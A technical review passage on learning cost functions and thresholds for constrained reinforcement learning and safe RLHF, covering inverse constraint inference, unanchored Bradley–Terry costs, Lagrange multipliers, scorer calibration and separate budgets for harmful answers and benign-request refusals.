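Designers can't always write a cost function by hand. A program can check whether a robot is in a cycle lane, but nobody can write a formula that picks out every harmful answer a language model might give. In such cases, designers can try to learn a cost function from people, by watching experts act or by asking people to judge what an agent has done. Both kinds of data show which behaviour is worse more clearly than they show how much bad behaviour is acceptable, so thresholds are usually harder to learn than costs.

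### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Inverse *constrained* reinforcement learning assumes the reward is known and infers what the expert is avoiding. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2020) gives a method for problems with finitely many states. The method assumes that the expert chooses among the permitted courses of action with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward. If the demonstrations never include something that would earn a high reward, it is probably forbidden.

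Suppose expert drivers make 20 of the delivery robot's trips, 15 by the middle route and 5 by the slow one. If the fast, middle and slow routes have rewards of 10, 7 and 6, the model predicts that unconstrained drivers would take the fast route on 94 per cent of trips. Forbidding the fast route makes each observed trip about 16 times as probable and raises the predicted share of middle-route trips to 73 per cent, close to the 75 per cent observed.

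The algorithm repeats this step, each time adding the prohibition that raises the likelihood most without ruling out a demonstration. It needs a stopping rule because forbidding anything the experts didn't do raises the likelihood at least slightly, so it would otherwise forbid every street on which no expert happened to drive.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to continuous states and actions. A neural network estimates how likely each action is to be permitted in each state. Training alternates between finding a policy that earns the most reward under the current constraint and adjusting the network to forbid actions that this policy takes but the expert does not.

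An algorithm that assumes the reward is known can mistake a missing part of the reward for a constraint. For example, if drivers avoid the fast route because of a toll that the designer left out of the reward, the algorithm will infer that the route is forbidden. A robot exempt from the toll would then avoid the route for no reason.

### Why demonstrations do not settle the cost or the threshold

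Even with the right reward, many pairs of cost and threshold explain the same behaviour. Suppose an expert takes the fast route on 37.5 per cent of trips and the slow route on the rest. A cost of 1 per incident with a threshold of 0.05 per trip explains this. So does a cost of 2 per incident with a threshold of 0.10, which is the same constraint in different units. But a cost of 1 for taking the fast route, with a threshold of 0.375, explains it equally well without counting incidents at all.

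The two limits lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. If the city opens an express road with a reward of 12 and a 20 per cent chance of an incident, a robot with the limit on incidents will mostly avoid it, but a robot with the limit on using the fast route can take it on every trip and have four times as many incidents as the expert ever allowed. More demonstrations in the old city would not show which limit the expert followed, since both fit them equally well, but demonstrations in a city with different roads might.

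Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid choosing between the explanations. They assume that several experts pursue different, unknown goals under the same constraints on expected costs. Expected costs are weighted sums of the shares of time spent in each state and action. If every demonstrated policy meets the limits, every mixture of them does too, so the agent can maximise its own reward over those mixtures without knowing the cost or the threshold.

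If one courier company always uses the middle route and another always uses the slow one, the delivery robot may use any mixture of the two. It may not use the fast route at all, even if the true limit would allow it on some trips. The method is safe because it permits only what experts have shown, so it needs experts with varied goals who all obeyed the rules. The safety guarantee covers only averages, and only in the environment where the experts acted.

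Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, question whether constraint inference needs specialized methods. The usual methods adjust a policy, a multiplier $\lambda$ and a cost function $C$ in nested loops. Because the policy trains on $R - \lambda C$, an algorithm that already learns $C$ can absorb $\lambda$ into it and learn the whole correction to the reward by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In their tests on simulated robots, this simpler method performed as well as earlier ones or better.

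This argument is convincing for a single task. It is weaker when the learned constraint must still work after the reward changes, because a correction of fixed size is then a fixed penalty and has the weakness that Yue and colleagues found in such corrections.

### Separate labels for help and harm

Developers of language models rarely have demonstrations of this kind. They commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In CMDP terms, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action.

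*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to combine this procedure with a constraint. In ordinary RLHF, annotators judge which of two responses is better overall, so they have to weigh a helpful answer to a dangerous question against a harmless refusal. Dai and colleagues had annotators compare responses on helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, where safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

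Annotators were more consistent when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent on a single overall preference. This gives some support to the conjecture by Ray and colleagues that it helps to keep "do"s and "don't"s apart, although agreement rates measure how reliably people label rather than how well a model learns.

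One model learned a reward from the helpfulness comparisons, and another learned a cost from the harm data. The language model was then trained to maximise average reward, with a Lagrange multiplier enforcing a limit on average cost. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53 per cent to 2.5 per cent, and human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. The researchers wrote new adversarial prompts and collected new labels between rounds, so the multiplier was not the only cause of these improvements.

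Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too strongly, and weights of 5 or more did the same for harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the constrained model. They tried no weights between 2 and 5, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same scheme to models that take images as well as text. It updates the logarithm of the multiplier by an amount proportional to the product of the multiplier and the current excess cost. This keeps the multiplier positive but makes it slow to recover once it is small. For the same violation, a multiplier that has fallen to 0.01 initially grows about 10,000 times more slowly than it would at 1.

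### Why comparisons alone cannot support a threshold

Reward and cost models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that annotators call response $y$ more harmful than $y'$ is

$$\Pr(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(C(x,y) - C(x,y')\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Each prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding any number $b(x)$ to the scores of all responses to a prompt $x$ leaves every prediction unchanged. This number can be different for each prompt.

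Suppose one cost model scores three responses at −1, 1 and 3, and another scores them at 4, 6 and 8. Both predict that annotators will call the third response more harmful than the second 88 per cent of the time, and no number of comparisons could show which model is right. If the cost limit is zero, one response meets it under the first model and none do under the second.

A fixed penalty does not have this problem. Adding $b(x)$ to the cost lowers the combined score of every response to prompt $x$ by the same amount, so the best response stays the best. A constraint therefore requires more from the human data than a penalty does. Shifting a score is equivalent to moving its threshold, so a designer who puts a limit on an unanchored score does not know what threshold they have effectively set. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*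 (2026) uses the same equivalence for convenience, subtracting each threshold from its score so that every limit becomes zero.

Dai and colleagues used the safe and unsafe labels to set the zero point of the cost. With $s = 1$ for an unsafe response and $s = -1$ for a safe one, they added the term $-\log \sigma(s\,C(x,y))$ to the training loss for each response. This is equivalent to comparing the response with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. If the labels alone determined the scores, a cost of 0 would mean that annotators are equally likely to call the response safe or unsafe, and a cost of −3 would mean a 5 per cent chance of being called unsafe.

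Even when zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, the average cost does not measure how often responses are harmful. If 60 per cent of responses have a cost of −4 and 40 per cent have a cost of 6, the average is zero, although annotators would almost certainly call 40 per cent of the responses unsafe. Dai and colleagues introduced an adjustable threshold to control the probability of harmful responses, but the same threshold can correspond to very different probabilities. An indicator cost, or a cost model that outputs a probability, would be easier to interpret.

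The comparisons can also conflict with the safety labels that anchor the costs at zero. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, point out that $K$ responses to a prompt have only $K$ labels but $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons. In their example, annotators consistently find one of two safe responses slightly more harmful. If there are five responses and the safer of the two has a cost of −0.9, the loss is lowest when the other has a cost of about 0.1, which is on the unsafe side of zero.

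The example depends on holding the safer response's cost at −0.9. If that cost were −4, the best cost for the other response would be about −1.6, and these costs would satisfy both the labels and the comparisons. A flexible cost model can lower both costs in this way, so the conflict is possible but not inevitable.

Pandit and colleagues also report a test on 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF data. The original cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. A classifier they trained on the safety labels alone missed 8 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 22 safe ones. These counts give the original model an accuracy of 58 per cent, whereas Dai and colleagues reported 85 to 96 per cent for theirs. The gap is too large to be due to chance, so the teams probably used different versions of the model, different data or different cut-offs.

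### Finding the point where a score stops being useful

A threshold on an unanchored score can still be meaningful if someone finds it by experiment. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) apply this approach to reward models in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. A reward model is only a proxy for what people want. As training pushes its score up, response quality first improves and then declines (over-optimisation). When developers combine several reward models, each has its own turning point, and Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlations between the models strongly affect where these points fall.

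One method constrains training so that no reward model's score goes past its turning point, beyond which a higher score goes with worse output. The Lagrange multipliers serve as weights on the reward models and change during training, so nobody has to choose them in advance.

Designers still have to locate the turning points. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes doing this for a single reward model. The researchers trained several agents to maximise its score without restraint, plotted that score against the score from a more trusted "gold" model, and took the most conservative turning point they saw. Moskovitz and colleagues also propose a way to search for the points during a single run. Both methods derive the threshold from a second, better measure of quality. The threshold applies only to one particular reward model, because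 retraining that model can shift all its scores.

### Penalising only the excess

Pandit and colleagues replace the multiplier as well as the cost model. Their language model maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\ J_C(\pi) - d\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ stays fixed. This differs from an ordinary fixed penalty because costs below the threshold are free. For the delivery robot with a limit of 0.05 incidents, every $\lambda$ above 50 gives the best constrained policy. The designer only has to choose a large enough weight, rather than the exact one.

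The excess cost is provably at most $\varepsilon$ if the weight $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The proof assumes that the best feasible policy has a non-negative average reward. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the required weight doubles. The guarantee is also weak at practical settings. With rewards up to 10 and the weight of 20 used in training, it allows an excess of 0.5 on a cost between 0 and 1.

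The most informative experiment changes the cost model and the training objective separately. Human evaluators judged the responses to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of requests designed to elicit harmful answers:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty on the excess | 67.5% | 62.5% |
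| New classifier | Lagrangian | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty on the excess | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Replacing the cost model helped more than replacing the objective, and making both changes helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The new classifier's training data included prompts modelled on JailbreakBench, which may have given it an advantage in this test.

The threshold probably had little to do with the result. The published settings list thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, but the cost is between 0 and 1, so it can never be that low. If those settings are read literally, the penalty always applied and the method was an ordinary fixed penalty. If Pandit and colleagues followed the sign convention of Safe RLHF, they allowed the predicted probability of harm to average up to 40 or 50 per cent. They also chose the penalty weight by trying several values. With a weight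 of 30, every response in their test was safe by the classifier's scores, but many had become much less helpful.

### Choosing the multiplier after training

Retraining a language model for every new threshold takes a lot of compute, but a small adjustment to an existing model can take much less. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports starting from a model trained with a fixed multiplier of 2 and letting the multiplier adapt for 20 more training steps, which took less than an hour. As expected, looser thresholds led to more helpful and less harmless responses.

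In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged. The model generates 20 responses to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$. To choose $\lambda$, they collected 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts and searched for the value at which the average cost meets the threshold. The search is simple because raising $\lambda$ never raises the expected cost in their formulation. The objective also penalizes departures from the original language model, so each $\lambda$ has a single best policy.

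They tried a range of limits on the average cost for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | Infeasible | – |

Here too, the multiplier measures how much helpfulness is lost for each small gain in harmlessness. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 makes the multiplier about ten times as large, a sign to the designer that the limit is close to what the model can achieve. At −5.00, choosing among the model's own responses is no longer enough to meet the limit.

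The cost limits are much harder to interpret as levels of safety. Chittepu and colleagues used a limit of −4 for a Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model of similar size, because the Llama model already had a low average cost and the Qwen model needed a more permissive limit. They describe training the cost model with the standard comparison objective, which does not determine where zero falls on the cost scale. Meeting a limit chosen from each model's existing behavior can show that the method controls the average cost, but not that either model is safe enough.

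The benefit also depended on the evaluator. Scores from separate reward and cost models showed a better balance between helpfulness and harmlessness with the calibrated multiplier than with no penalty or a larger one, but GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same ratings at all three settings. Its ratings of the two qualities had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models, so Chittepu and colleagues suspect it was mostly rating overall quality. Safe RLHF, which does retrain the language model, still had the best balance overall.

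### Separate budgets for harm and refusal

If the only limit is on harm, a language model can meet it by refusing everything, just as the delivery robot can meet its limits by leaving orders in the depot. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) sets a limit on each kind of failure. A vision-language model with 2 billion parameters should give real help with at most 10 per cent of harmful requests and refuse at most 10 per cent of benign ones. Each limit has its own multiplier. Both costs are probabilities that an existing scoring model assigns to the response, so the average of each cost is meant to be the rate of that failure.

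The scorer has to do two different jobs. To improve the policy, it only has to rank the responses to a prompt correctly. To adjust the multiplier, its average has to equal the true rate. If it overstates the rate by $b$, the multiplier stops changing when the reported rate equals the budget $\varepsilon$, and the true rate is then

$$h = \varepsilon - b.$$

A scorer that overstates the harm rate by $b$ turns a budget of $\varepsilon$ into a true limit of $\varepsilon - b$. With a budget of 10 per cent, overstating the rate by 4 percentage points lowers the true limit to 6 per cent, and understating it by 4 points raises the limit to 14 per cent. Larger errors make the budget ineffective, because the multiplier rises to its cap if $\varepsilon - b$ is below the lowest rate the model can reach and falls to zero if it is above the rate the model already has.

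Han's first scorer, a general-purpose open model, put the policy's refusal rate on benign requests at 18 per cent when the real rate was 2 per cent. Meeting the 10 per cent budget would have required a real refusal rate of −6 per cent, so the multiplier on refusals kept rising. This penalised a model that rarely refused and worked against the limit on harm.

To correct the scorer, Han labelled a sample of about 200 training responses for each question and fitted a curve that converts scores into rates without reversing their order. Han used the corrected scores for the multipliers and penalties but kept the original ones in the reward, because the curve has flat steps that would give different responses the same score. Averaged over three runs, the share of harmful responses to 1,037 held-out adversarial prompts was 8.9 per cent without a budget, 7.6 per cent with the uncorrected scorer and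 4.8 per cent with the corrected one. Refusals of benign requests stayed at 1 to 2 per cent in the larger of the two tests. A written instruction to decline harmful requests reduced the harmful share to 5.0 per cent, but the model refused 25 per cent of a smaller set of benign requests.

To isolate the effect of the average, Han distorted the scores of a second scorer, Jev, without changing their order. The budgets were 10 per cent each time:

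| Scores used for the budgets | Final multiplier on harm | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 10.0 (the cap) | 7.1% |
| Unchanged | 1.4 | 7.5% |
| Corrected | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| Deflated | 0 | 12.2% |

The deflated scores ranked responses exactly as well as the others, but they made the constraint inactive. The inflated scores did not produce the safest model either, because the multiplier on refusals had also reached its cap and counteracted their effect.

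Developers usually choose scorers for how well they rank responses, but even a good classifier can make a strict budget impossible to meet. Pandit and colleagues' classifier flagged 4.7 per cent of safe responses, so a harmless model would exceed a 2 per cent limit on flagged responses. To meet a 5 per cent limit, a model could give harmful responses only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

Han also found a problem in GRPO, the fine-tuning algorithm that Girgis and colleagues adapted. On harmful requests, the reward is 1 minus the probability of harm $p$, so subtracting the penalty $\lambda p$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier, gives $1 - (1+\lambda)p$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in the group, which contains the same factor $1+\lambda$, so the multiplier cancels out. In runs with standard GRPO, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, and harm was no lower than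 without a budget. The best results above used Girgis and colleagues' remedy of standardising the reward and costs separately.

Tightening the budget reduced harm when the scorer was reasonably accurate. With Jev's unchanged scores, budgets of 20, 10 and 5 per cent led to harm rates of 12.0, 7.6 and 6.5 per cent in one run each. The 20 per cent budget had almost no effect, and training ended before the model met the 5 per cent budget. Fixing the multiplier at 1.42, its final value in the 10 per cent run, left harm at 12.0 per cent. Designers therefore can't assume that a final multiplier will work as a fixed weight in a new run.

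Correcting a scorer makes its measured rate of harm agree with one set of labels, but people and models disagree about what counts as harmful. In one run with the corrected open scorer, a judge given only the text rated 7.1 per cent of responses harmful, while a judge also given the images rated 12.6 per cent harmful. The difference is more than half of the 10 per cent budget, which the model met according to the text-only judge and exceeded according to the other. A human annotator who labelled 200 responses agreed more closely with the text-only judge.

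Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, show that a constrained problem is equivalent to choosing the policy that does best against the worst weights in a suitable set. Lagrangian training therefore protects against a badly chosen weight, but it doesn't correct errors in the costs or thresholds, which it takes as given. Their broader method can also protect against errors in other parts of the objective if the designer can say how large those errors might be.

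### Averages and individual prompts

Dai and colleagues first wrote their constraint for every possible response to every prompt, then replaced it with an average because the strict version was hard to enforce by reinforcement learning. Under any average over situations, good behaviour in some can offset bad behaviour in others. Learned costs make such offsetting easier because they can be far below zero. If a model answers nine prompts at a cost of −4 and one with detailed harmful instructions at a cost of 10, its average cost is −2.6.

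*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) removes these credits by counting only each prompt's own excess. The constraint becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max\bigl(0,\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[C(x,y)]\bigr)\Bigr] \le 0.$$

In the example, the nine harmless answers now count as zero and the harmful one still counts as 10, so the model fails. But the left side can't be negative, so this constraint brings back the difficulties of a zero threshold.

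A limit on each prompt also makes errors in the cost model more serious. If the cost model wrongly flags a harmless answer to a question about lock-picking in a novel, the language model can keep that answer and still meet an average limit, but a per-prompt limit forces it to change the answer. Pandit and colleagues decided against enforcing their limit on every response during training because they expected the result to be brittle.

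When choosing among several finished responses, the system applies the cost limit to each one. It generates ten responses and picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for any cost above the limit. With a large enough penalty, the chosen response exceeds the limit by very little, as long as at least one of the ten meets it. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 when the same procedure used the Safe RLHF models.

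Safe RLHF also gives no formal assurance that the finished model meets even the average limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. This protects against an unlucky sample of prompts and responses, but not against a cost model that is wrong in the same direction on most of them.

The experiments described here used small open models, with no more than about 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how leading laboratories train their largest models. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes Meta's use of an explicit threshold without a multiplier. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The language model trained on the safety score if the prompt was likely to elicit an unsafe response or the response's safety score was below 0.15, and on the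 helpfulness score otherwise. The rule applied to each response, so a safe answer to one prompt could not offset an unsafe answer to another, but it set no limit on how often unsafe answers could occur.
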